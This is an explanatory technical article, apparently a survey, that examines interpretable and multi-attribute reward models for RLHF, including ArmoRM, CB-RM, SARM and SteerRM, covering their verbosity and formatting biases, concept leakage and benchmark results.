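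### Weights that depend on the prompt

The gate is a neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. It takes the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input and outputs 19 weights. A softmax function makes the weights non-negative with a sum of 1. The gate adds almost no computation because the backbone already computes this hidden state when it processes the prompt and response. Two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights.

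Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten preference datasets with about a million pairs in total. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra number, a learned scale s that starts at 100:

−log σ(s · (R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)))

The scale is necessary because attribute scores lie roughly between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1, so rewards differ only slightly. A response that leads by 0.04 would win with probability 0.51 without the scale and 0.98 with s = 100. The reward that ArmoRM returns doesn't include s. A developer who trains a policy on it with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would get very weak optimization, because the optimal policy would favor that response by a factor of only exp(0.4), or about 1.5. They would have to rescale the reward or use a much smaller β.

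The loss favors any gate weights that reproduce the preference labels, whether or not they emphasize safety on dangerous prompts. With two helpfulness heads and four overall scores, many weightings give nearly the same reward, so the exact split between similar heads is partly arbitrary. A developer inspecting the gate would learn more from the total weight of similar heads than from each weight alone.

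An earlier model with a similar aim, *DMoERM* (2024), identifies the kind of task and then combines hidden representations for several "capability points", such as skills the task needs. Separate small networks turn those representations into scores that a developer can read. The model computes its final reward from the representations, so the reward can depend on information that the displayed scores leave out. In ArmoRM, the displayed scores and weights fully determine the reward, after a correction to the scores.

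### The verbosity correction

Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads' scores were highly correlated with verbosity. This is a little surprising, since the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity in the human HelpSteer ratings is only 0.26. The GPT-4 ratings or the backbone may be responsible. ArmoRM's gate can't output a negative weight to counteract such a bias, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the HelpSteer verbosity score, c_v, from every attribute score:

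cₖ′ = cₖ − λₖ · c_v

They choose each λₖ so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λₖ has a simple formula. The correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, and

Cov(cₖ − λₖ · c_v, c_v) = Cov(cₖ, c_v) − λₖ · Var(c_v)

Setting this to zero gives

λₖ = Cov(cₖ, c_v) / Var(c_v)

This is also the slope from a regression of the attribute score on verbosity. Here is an invented example with four responses:

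| Verbosity | Helpfulness | Adjusted helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

The covariance is 0.015 and the variance of verbosity is 0.05, so λ = 0.3. After the correction, the longest response drops from first place to second. This is an improvement if the response scored highest only because the head overrates length, but if its extra detail made it more helpful, the correction has removed a real difference. The calculation can't distinguish these cases, because it uses only the scores.

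ArmoRM actually uses the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values. This gives no formula for λₖ, but raising λₖ can only lower the correlation, so a developer can search for the value that brings it closest to zero. In the example, 0.3 works for both kinds of correlation.

The correction changes what the gate's weights mean. Substituting the adjusted scores into the reward gives

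R = Σₖ wₖ(x) · cₖ − (Σₖ wₖ(x) · λₖ) · c_v

The second term is a penalty on verbosity, equal to the gate-weighted sum of the λs. It doesn't appear among the gate's outputs. If the rule also applies to the verbosity head itself, as the formula implies, that head has λ = 1 and an adjusted score of zero. Any weight that the gate gives it then has no effect on the reward. The next example, also invented, shows the penalty for two prompts:

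| Attribute | λ | Gate weight, cooking question | Gate weight, dangerous request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Effective weight on verbosity** | | **−0.25** | **−0.13** |

The gate gives verbosity no weight on either prompt, yet the reward penalizes it on both. The penalty is almost twice as large on the cooking question, an unintended result of the gate giving more weight to helpfulness there, since helpfulness has a larger λ than correctness or safety. A developer who increases the weight on helpfulness also increases the penalty on length. An explanation of a particular reward should therefore include the effective weights. Multiplying the gate's output by the correction matrix stored in the released model gives these weights.

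The correlation between the adjusted score and verbosity is zero only on UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.3, but on another set of prompts the helpfulness score rises by 0.5 for each unit of verbosity. The adjusted score still rises by 0.2 per unit, so some of the bias remains. On yes-or-no questions, the helpfulness score might already fall by 0.2 per unit, and the correction would make it fall by 0.5. Training a policy on the reward changes the mix of responses again, so the correlation can change too.

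Even on UltraFeedback, the total reward can correlate with verbosity when none of the individual heads do. An adjusted score could rise with verbosity on coding prompts and fall with it on casual chat, so that the two trends cancel overall. If the gate gives that head more weight on coding prompts, they no longer cancel. The correction also removes correlation across the whole dataset, while the reward is used only to compare responses to the same prompt.

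### Explaining the benchmark gain

Wang and colleagues reported these RewardBench results in 2024:

| Category | HelpSteer2, Nemotron-4 340B | ArmoRM, Llama-3 8B | Bradley-Terry, Llama-3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 95.8 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 87.1 | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 91.5 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior sets | 67.4 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| **Overall** | **89.3** | **89.0** | **83.6** |

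NVIDIA reported an overall score of 92.0% for the 340B model. The score here is lower because this average includes a fifth category of older test sets. *RewardBench* (2024) gives that category half weight because it is noisy and its tasks lack clear definitions. Without that category, ArmoRM scores 90.8%.

ArmoRM's backbone came from the Bradley-Terry model in the last column, so the comparison is fairly direct. ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher overall, mostly because of gains on Chat-Hard and Reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on Chat. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that both the attribute heads and the gate are effective. But ArmoRM adds attribute ratings, a million preference pairs for the gate, weights that depend on the prompt and a correction for verbosity, and the paper has no ablation experiment that removes these one at a time.

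The frozen backbone narrows down the possible explanations. ArmoRM's reward, like the Bradley-Terry model's, is a linear function of the hidden state:

R(x, y) = v(x) · h(x, y), where v(x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · (uₖ − λₖ · u_v)

The Bradley-Terry model uses one direction v for every prompt, and ArmoRM computes a new one each time. The information that raised the score from 83.6% to 89.0% must already have been in the backbone's hidden states, and ArmoRM found better ways to read it. Four cheap experiments on the same hidden states would show how:

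- Fit a single direction to the gate's million pairs, with no attributes. This measures the effect of the extra preference data.
- Give the 19 heads fixed weights, to measure what the gate adds.
- Train a gate over 19 unnamed directions, learned from the preference pairs alone. If this does as well, the attribute names are not the source of the accuracy.
- Set every λ to zero, to measure the effect of the verbosity correction.

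Other experiments suggest that data alone could account for a gap of this size. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 ordinary Bradley-Terry models with different base models, settings and preference data. Their best model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 63.7% on the new benchmark when trained on one preference dataset, 64.5% when trained on another and 73.3% when trained on both. Three of their single-score models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored between 88.6% and 89.3% on the original RewardBench without attributes or a gate, though their base model was newer than ArmoRM's.

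RewardBench 2 is harder than the original. Most of its questions have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%, and about 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. ArmoRM scored 66.5% in an evaluation from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), while the best model in Malik and colleagues' results, which also has 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1%. The Skywork evaluation covers seven benchmarks and includes FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama-3 8B. FsfairX scores 84.7% on RewardBench without the prior sets, the same as the model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone.

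| Benchmark | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 90.4 | +5.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 | +3.6 |
| PPE, human preferences | 63.1 | 60.6 | −2.5 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.1 | 60.6 | −0.5 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 64.6 | −5.6 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | 69.2 | −1.3 |
| JudgeBench | 59.9 | 59.7 | −0.2 |
| **Average** | **67.5** | **67.4** | **−0.1** |

ArmoRM is better on the two RewardBench tests and worse on the other five, though some of the differences are too small to mean much. On average, the attributes, the gate and the extra data made no difference to accuracy. One possible reason for the mixed results is that developers made choices that suited the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this of existing reward models in general, because those models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench are less closely related than the scores of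 models that Malik and colleagues trained.

ArmoRM's 97.3% on Reasoning didn't transfer to a later test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how well reward models separate correct answers from incorrect ones, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. ArmoRM scored 0.659 on competition math, 0.549 on graduate-level science questions and 0.538 on programming problems. By September 2025, ArmoRM ranked 24th on the original RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

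A reward model with high benchmark accuracy doesn't necessarily train a policy well either. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling well, with a correlation of 0.87, but those of reinforcement learning poorly. One Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9% raised a Tulu policy's average score on other tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8% raised it to 60.2. They conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same line of models.

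### Concept directions and the missing gate

ArmoRM's lack of an accuracy advantage wouldn't matter much if its scores were easier to interpret. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has a single score. For each of six concepts, Nadaf used pairs of contrasting texts to find a direction in each model's hidden states, then measured the cosine between that direction and the reward direction. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

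| Concept | Cosine, Skywork | Cosine, ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept. The model without named attributes looks about four times as interpretable as ArmoRM, which has them, but the comparison has serious problems.

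ArmoRM's reward direction changes with each prompt because the gate sets it. Nadaf used the average of the 19 head directions without the gate, acknowledging that this is an approximation, and also left out the verbosity correction. The figures in the table therefore describe a reward that ArmoRM never computes. Averaging can also lower the cosine for a concept that closely matches one head. If the 19 directions were perpendicular and equally long, a concept that matched one of them exactly would have a cosine of only 1/√19, or about 0.23, with their average. That is a reduction by a factor of 4.4, slightly more than the ratio of 0.340 to 0.080. The real directions probably overlap, which would make the reduction smaller, but averaging could still explain much of the difference between those two figures.

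A low cosine doesn't show that a head ignores a concept, either. Suppose a concept shifts one very noisy number in the hidden state by 10 and one very stable number by 1. A regression will put nearly all its weight on the stable number because it is the better predictor. This head detects the concept well, but its direction has a cosine of about 0.1 with the concept's. ArmoRM's heads are regressions on a frozen model, so this could affect them more than it affects Skywork's reward.

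Nadaf also added each concept direction to the hidden states and measured how much the reward changed. For helpfulness, the slope was 0.847 in Skywork and 0.0079 in ArmoRM, about a hundred times smaller. Most of this difference comes from the models' reward scales, which don't affect the cosines. In the helpfulness pairs, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Dividing each slope by that gap gives 0.13 and 0.10, so helpfulness has a similar relative effect in the two models. For agreement, the same division gives 0.16 and 0.04, which is still a large difference.

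The preference between two responses emerged at more varied depths in ArmoRM's layers than in Skywork's. This measurement also used the same average direction, so the gate played no part in it, although Nadaf describes the result as just what a gate would cause.

A better test would check that each of the 19 heads matches the concept it is named after more closely than it matches the other concepts. The library already provides the separate directions. Cosine similarities would still need support from experiments that change the hidden states. Nadaf's main finding is that the parts of a model that seem to contribute most to the reward are often not the parts that affect it most when altered. For ArmoRM, the average rank correlation between apparent contribution and the effect of alteration was −0.03, although this comes from only three pairs of responses.

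### Changing one attribute at a time

The most direct way to find out what a score measures is to change one property of a response and see whether the score changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to make responses longer or more positive, for example, while changing nothing else. But GPT-4o also changes other things, such as typos and formatting, so a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to reward whatever attribute the researchers asked for.

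Their solution is to rewrite each response twice. To measure the effect of length on a short response, they lengthen it, then shorten the result. They compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. GPT-4o produced both rewrites, so its habitual edits should cancel out. The estimate is correct on average if those edits are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute.

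One of Reber and colleagues' examples with ArmoRM is a casually written answer about the history of video games. The original scored 0.117, the longer version 0.155 and the version shortened again 0.147. The apparent effect of length is 0.038 when the longer version is compared with the original, but only 0.007 when it is compared with the other rewrite. Across the eight randomly chosen length examples they print for this dataset, the average apparent effect falls from 0.019 to 0.002. Eight examples are too few to show that the verbosity correction works, but they do show how easily the effect of tidier writing can be mistaken for a length bias.

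Reber and colleagues also tested ArmoRM on 5,148 HelpSteer responses. They resampled the data to strengthen the association between helpfulness and complexity, until every complex response was helpful and every simple one was unhelpful. The reward model didn't change, so its sensitivity to helpfulness shouldn't have changed either. A simple comparison of average rewards showed a growing effect of helpfulness, while the estimates from rewriting stayed nearly constant. Validating attribute scores by correlating them with ratings can mislead in the same way. On the most extreme version of these data, a head that responded only to complexity would look like a good helpfulness head.

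Pairs that differ in one respect can also reveal social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models including ArmoRM on sentences identical except for a pronoun. Neither sentence is better, so a consistent preference shows that the reward is sensitive to gender. They compared models by how often each one prefers a given version, because the size of a reward difference depends on the model's scale.

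They also tested whether the models prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. ArmoRM was right on 90.5% of pairs in its best category of harm but only 76.4% of pairs about discrimination. A developer couldn't see this difference from ArmoRM's safety score, because the model has a single safety head, trained on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. Eurus-RM-7B also scored 76.4% on discrimination, so the weakness isn't specific to ArmoRM.

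These studies test the final reward, in which an error in one head can cancel an error in another. To validate a head, researchers would apply the same method to its own score. For each attribute j, they would create pairs of responses that differ only in j, have people check that nothing else changed, and calculate

Eₖⱼ = average of (cₖ(response with more of j) − cₖ(response with less of j)) / sdₖ

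where sdₖ is the standard deviation of head k's scores on ordinary responses. A valid head has a large effect for its own attribute and small effects for the others. If the correctness score rises by 0.2 standard deviations when a true date replaces a false one, and by 0.6 when the tone becomes more confident, it is mainly a score for confidence. The two helpfulness heads should respond to the same edits in similar ways, unless their raters meant different things by the word.

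Some attributes are harder to isolate than others. Reber and colleagues found that making a neutral question more negative produced odd phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". Helpfulness and correctness are hard to change separately because their definitions overlap. Artificial errors may also be too easy to detect. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality questions for RewardBench 2, reward models were worse at detecting mistakes that language models made naturally than mistakes made on request. A correctness head should therefore be tested on both kinds.

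Researchers already treat ArmoRM's heads as valid measures of the attributes they are named after. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a 1-billion-parameter policy on preferences from pairs of equally weighted ArmoRM heads. It then evaluates the policy on five heads, three of which were not used in training, to test how it handles new preferences. If the honesty head responds mostly to tone, a higher honesty score on this test mostly reflects a change in tone. Using different heads for training and evaluation doesn't remove the problem, because all 19 take the same frozen hidden state as input and can share errors.

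## Concept bottleneck reward models

ArmoRM's attributes depend on which ratings existing datasets contain. For CB-RM, Laguna and colleagues chose ten concepts in advance: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. They had one judge model compare pairs of responses on all ten. CB-RM also estimates its uncertainty about each concept, which helps a developer decide which labels to pay for.

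### A distribution for each concept

A language model converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. From this embedding, a small network predicts a normal distribution for each concept k, with mean μₖ(x, y) and variance σₖ²(x, y). A gate sets the ten weights from the prompt. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x, y), where cₖ(x, y) ~ N(μₖ(x, y), σₖ²(x, y))

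A concept label records which of two responses is better on one concept, such as which is more readable. CB-RM treats the two scores as independent, so their difference also has a normal distribution:

cₖ(x, A) − cₖ(x, B) ~ N(μₖ(x, A) − μₖ(x, B), σₖ²(x, A) + σₖ²(x, B))

Suppose A and B have mean readability scores of 1.2 and 0.7, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, so A's score is higher with probability 0.69.

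### Choosing which labels to collect

UltraFeedback, the dataset in this experiment, has 63,967 prompts with four responses each. That makes six possible pairs per prompt, and comparing all of them on ten concepts would take about 3.8 million judgments. Active learning reduces the cost by training on a few labels, using the model to pick the most useful ones to collect next, and then training again. Laguna and colleagues added 320 labels per round and discarded the oldest once they had 32,000. They compared four ways of choosing:

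- Random selection is the baseline.
- Variance selection takes the labels with the largest predicted variance in the difference between the two scores.
- Influence selection fixes one concept's score at a set value and measures how much the difference in reward changes. It adds 0.1 times the variance to this number and takes the labels with the highest totals.
- Expected information gain estimates how much a label would reduce the model's uncertainty.

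Let p be the probability that a particular version of the model, with parameters θ, assigns to one answer. The expected information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

EIG = H(E_θ[p]) − E_θ[H(p)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which version of the model was right. (The paper prints the two terms in reverse order, which would make every gain zero or negative. This is presumably a misprint.) Here is an invented example with two equally plausible versions:

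| Label | Version 1 | Version 2 | Total uncertainty | Remaining uncertainty | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Safety | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |

The readability label is worth collecting because the two versions make different predictions about it, so the answer would favor one of them. The safety label is already certain. The coherence label is as uncertain as the readability label, but both versions give each answer a 50% probability, so collecting it would not help to choose between them.

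Variance selection ignores the predicted means, so it can waste money on labels that are already predictable. If the mean difference is 5 and the variance is 2, the model already gives one response a probability above 99.9% of being better. Variance selection would still choose this label over one with a mean difference of 0 and a variance of 1. Influence selection can also choose predictable labels, because a concept usually has the most influence on the reward when its weight is large and the two responses differ a lot.

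The paper doesn't describe how different versions of the model are sampled. If the samples come only from the predicted normal distributions, the information gain is highest for labels with a large variance and a mean difference near zero. Information gain would then be an improved variance rule, and would be less reliable for identifying labels that are truly 50/50 than the table suggests.

### Results on UltraFeedback

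Laguna and colleagues used embeddings from Llama-2 7B, which was released before UltraFeedback. A judge based on GPT-4o scored each pair of responses on each concept from 0 (the first is clearly better) to 1 (the second is clearly better). Over five random seeds, expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest, followed by influence selection, while variance selection made little difference. Preference accuracy was about the same for all four methods.

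Laguna and colleagues calculated the preference labels as a linear combination of the judge's ten concept scores, so the labels did not come from people either. The ten concepts therefore account for every preference by construction, and a weighted sum is the right kind of rule for combining them. This means the experiment can't show whether ten concepts are enough to explain what people prefer. They suggest that noisy or biased feedback caused the instability in preference accuracy, but in this setup any such noise came from GPT-4o. Because the same judge scored all ten concepts, a good overall impression of a response could also have raised several scores at once.

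The experiment compares ways of choosing labels, but doesn't compare CB-RM with ArmoRM or an ordinary reward model. Nobody trained a policy on CB-RM's reward. The result is therefore evidence about how to learn a judge's concept labels from few examples, but provides little evidence about whether the concept scores would stay accurate if a policy were optimized against them.

Laguna and colleagues object that ArmoRM repeats concepts, that its ratings are spread unevenly across datasets, and that its developers did not evaluate the individual concept scores. These criticisms are fair, and CB-RM's uniform labels address the first two. Their objection that ArmoRM assumes access to all concept labels is less convincing, because ArmoRM's training loss skips missing ratings, although its developers had no method for choosing which ratings to collect.

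Their remaining objection is that ArmoRM's encoder had already been trained on the same preference data. To show why this matters, they repeated their experiment with Llama-3 8B, whose pretraining data probably included UltraFeedback. Its embeddings already had strong linear correlations with the target concepts, and extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. Testing on such an encoder could make an active learning method look useless, or make a concept predictor look better than it would on new data.

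Llama-3 may also represent these concepts more clearly because it is a better model. Its training data could have included UltraFeedback's original ratings, which cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, but not the GPT-4o labels, which Laguna and colleagues created for their study. If exposure to the data explains the result, the correlations should be stronger for the four concepts in the original ratings than for readability or coherence.

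### Leakage under joint training

CB-RM learns its concept scores and its reward together, with equal weight on the two losses, so errors in predicting preferences can change the concept scores. Suppose raters like bullet points, which are not on the list of concepts. Training could widen the gap between two responses' readability scores from 0.2 to 0.6 whenever the more readable response also has bullet points. The more readable response still scores higher, so concept accuracy stays the same, but part of the "readability" reward is a reward for bullet points.

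Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a bottleneck:

- Independent training fits the concept scores to the concept labels and separately fits the combination rule to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits the concept scores first, then fits the combination rule to the predicted scores.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing λ · (concept loss) + (final loss), where λ sets the weight on the concepts.

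With independent or sequential training, the final loss never changes the concept scores, which can reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained network misidentified the species in 19.9% of bird photographs, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. On knee x-rays, the typical error in the grade was 0.418 for both joint and sequential training and 0.435 for independent training. A combination rule trained only on true concept values can't learn to rely less on a concept that the network predicts badly.

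Sequential training doesn't remove all leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes how leakage arises when the combination rule receives continuous scores instead of yes-or-no values. Scores of 0.81 and 0.93 can both mean "correct", while the difference between them reflects something else about the response. Rounding the scores limits leakage but also discards legitimate information about how much better one response is than another.

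*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that joint training also stops the concept probabilities from reflecting the network's real confidence in each concept. This could be a particular problem for CB-RM, because it uses that confidence to choose new labels.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor test for leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two jointly trained image networks, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and final label correctly. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true values, the first network's accuracy matched that of a combination rule trained on true values. The second network's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower, so it had relied heavily on extra information in its concept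 scores.

They measure this extra information for each concept as

CTLₖ = max(0, I(ĉₖ; y) − I(cₖ; y)) / H(y)

Here cₖ is the true concept, ĉₖ is the predicted score, y is the final label, I is mutual information and H is entropy. The measure is positive when the predicted score contains more information about the final label than the true concept does. A companion measure applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. For example, it detects a correctness score that also contains information about verbosity.

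Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that covers all the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate leakage, they train two classifiers to predict the final label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the predicted scores. If the average log loss falls from 0.50 to 0.42 with the predicted scores added, the estimated leakage is 0.08. In their synthetic data, leakage fell as they increased λ in a jointly trained network. The estimates depend on the classifier, and some were negative, although true leakage cannot be negative.

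Laguna is an author of both this paper and the CB-RM paper, but the CB-RM experiments don't include the measure. Applying it would require some care, because a binary label shows only that response A is more helpful, while a score that reflects only helpfulness also shows how much more. Since the size of the difference helps predict the overall preference, the measure would count it as leakage. Using the judge's original scores from 0 to 1 as the true concepts would avoid most of this problem.

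A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated Parisini and colleagues' measure for four kinds of image network, using one seed each. The lowest score, 0.002, went to a network whose concepts had little leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of from them. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052. ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, scored highest, at 0.108. CB-RM also predicts distributions, but only over a single number for each concept, so it may leak less.

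*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of species correctly. A network with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate. The larger network also responded well to corrections because its training included predicting the species with true values in place of its concept scores. For each species, about 4.3 of the network's five most important inputs matched those of the strict bottleneck, compared with 2.0 when training left out this step.

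This is a good argument for putting the extra information in separate, unnamed units, where a developer can see how much they contribute to the output. The argument is weaker for reward models, because a policy can learn to exploit whatever the unnamed units reward, while the images given to a bird classifier aren't optimized to raise its score. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage networks to rely on spurious features, but sets this concern aside as a general problem of neural networks.

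### SARM and features named after training

Another response to an incomplete list is to have no list. SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, learns its features from text without concept labels and names them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's hidden state h as a small number of active features chosen from a very large set, then reconstructs h from them. SARM's encoder keeps only the K largest activations:

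z = TopK(W(h − b))

Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on hidden states from halfway through a Llama-3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. They then froze the encoder, discarded the model's later layers, and trained the earlier layers and a set of weights on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is Σᵢ wᵢ · zᵢ. The version built on the 8B model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

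To name a feature, Zhang and colleagues collected texts that activate it and asked GPT-4o to describe what those texts have in common. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", but its examples include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who increased its weight to encourage ethical answers might get more polite closing lines. In the extended version of the paper, they list the same sentence about reusable code under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the features will match the concepts people want.

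SARM's accuracy is good for its size. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5% for ArmoRM and 71.8% for an 8-billion-parameter single-score model from the group that released SARM's preference data. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4%, so the pretrained features contribute to accuracy. SARM scored highest among the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, but an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 84.1%.

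SARM's explanation of each reward is also exact at the last step. SARM computes the reward directly from its features, so removing a feature changes the reward by exactly wᵢ · zᵢ. This avoids the gap that Nadaf found between a component's apparent contribution and its actual effect. However, the layers below the frozen encoder keep changing during reward training, so a feature may come to respond to different texts than it did in the original model. Naming the features after this training helps, but the loss doesn't keep a feature to a single meaning. The leakage measures above can't detect this problem because they compare scores with true concept labels, which SARM doesn't have.

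Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change one preference by editing one weight. They multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Rewards rose for preferred responses to safety prompts, while the distribution of all other rewards barely changed. But that distribution combines the rejected responses to safety prompts with every response to unrelated prompts, so a rise among the rejected safety responses would be hard to see. The paper doesn't report how often the safe response scored higher than the unsafe one before and after the edit, which would be more useful.

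### SteerRM and features for formatting

*SteerRM* uses sparse features to correct an existing reward model without retraining it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain text. They looked for features in the first ten layers that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets the ten strongest of these features to zero and reconstructs the hidden state from the remaining features.

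They tested six reward models on RM-Bench. The incorrect response has better formatting in Hard comparisons, the correct one does in Easy comparisons, and both have the same formatting in Normal comparisons. On average, SteerRM raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard comparisons and lowered it by 5.1 on Easy ones and 1.0 on Normal ones. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. Removing a bias toward formatting should produce this pattern, since the bias helps on Easy comparisons as much as it hurts on Hard ones.

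Most of the bias remained, though. The average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell from 41.9 points to 29.5. Other features may carry information about formatting, or the better-formatted responses may differ in other ways, such as length.

One of the six models, URM, combines five named HelpSteer2 attributes through a gate. Before any correction, it had the highest accuracy of the six on Hard comparisons, but that was only 53.7%, barely above chance. SteerRM raised it to 61.0%, so the named attributes had not kept formatting from affecting the reward.

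Sun and colleagues also took the ten features they had found in one reward model, Skywork, and suppressed them in others. The results for the Tulu reward model show the risk:

| Features suppressed in Tulu | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| Ten found in Tulu | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| Ten found in Skywork | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |

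Suppressing Skywork's features improved Tulu's performance on Hard comparisons but lowered it by 10 points on Normal ones, where formatting can't affect the choice. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses some of those features to judge clarity or structure. A feature can respond to the same text in two reward models but affect their rewards differently.

SteerRM selects features by how they respond to a controlled change rather than by their automatically generated descriptions, which would have been a poor guide. Sun and colleagues print these descriptions for five of the formatting features, and only one mentions formatting. A feature that responds to Markdown headers and code blocks is described as "terms related to software installation and usage instructions", presumably because software manuals contain many of both.

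## Attributes scored by prompted language models

Developers must train the attribute heads of ArmoRM, CB-RM and NVIDIA's models on labels. A general-purpose language model can score an attribute from a written description, so adding an attribute takes only a new prompt. The developer still has to choose weights for combining the scores. Compositional preference models (2023) derive these weights from human preferences, while OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) derive them from written safety rules and add the combined score to that of an ordinary reward model.

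### Fourteen attributes and a logistic regression

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) listed 13 attributes of a good reply and wrote a prompt for scoring each one. For factuality, the language model rates the reply from 1 ("egregiously incorrect") to 10 ("fully correct"). They tried two scorers, GPT-3.5 and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, and added reply length as a fourteenth attribute. After rescaling each attribute's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, they fitted a logistic regression to human preferences. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward and the same weights for every user prompt. The scorer isn't trained on the preference data, so fitting the weights can't encode extra information in the scores, whereas joint training in CB-RM can.

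These are the weights for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. Some attribute names here are the reverse of the originals, so that higher scores are better on every attribute except length.

| Attribute | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5 scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
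| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

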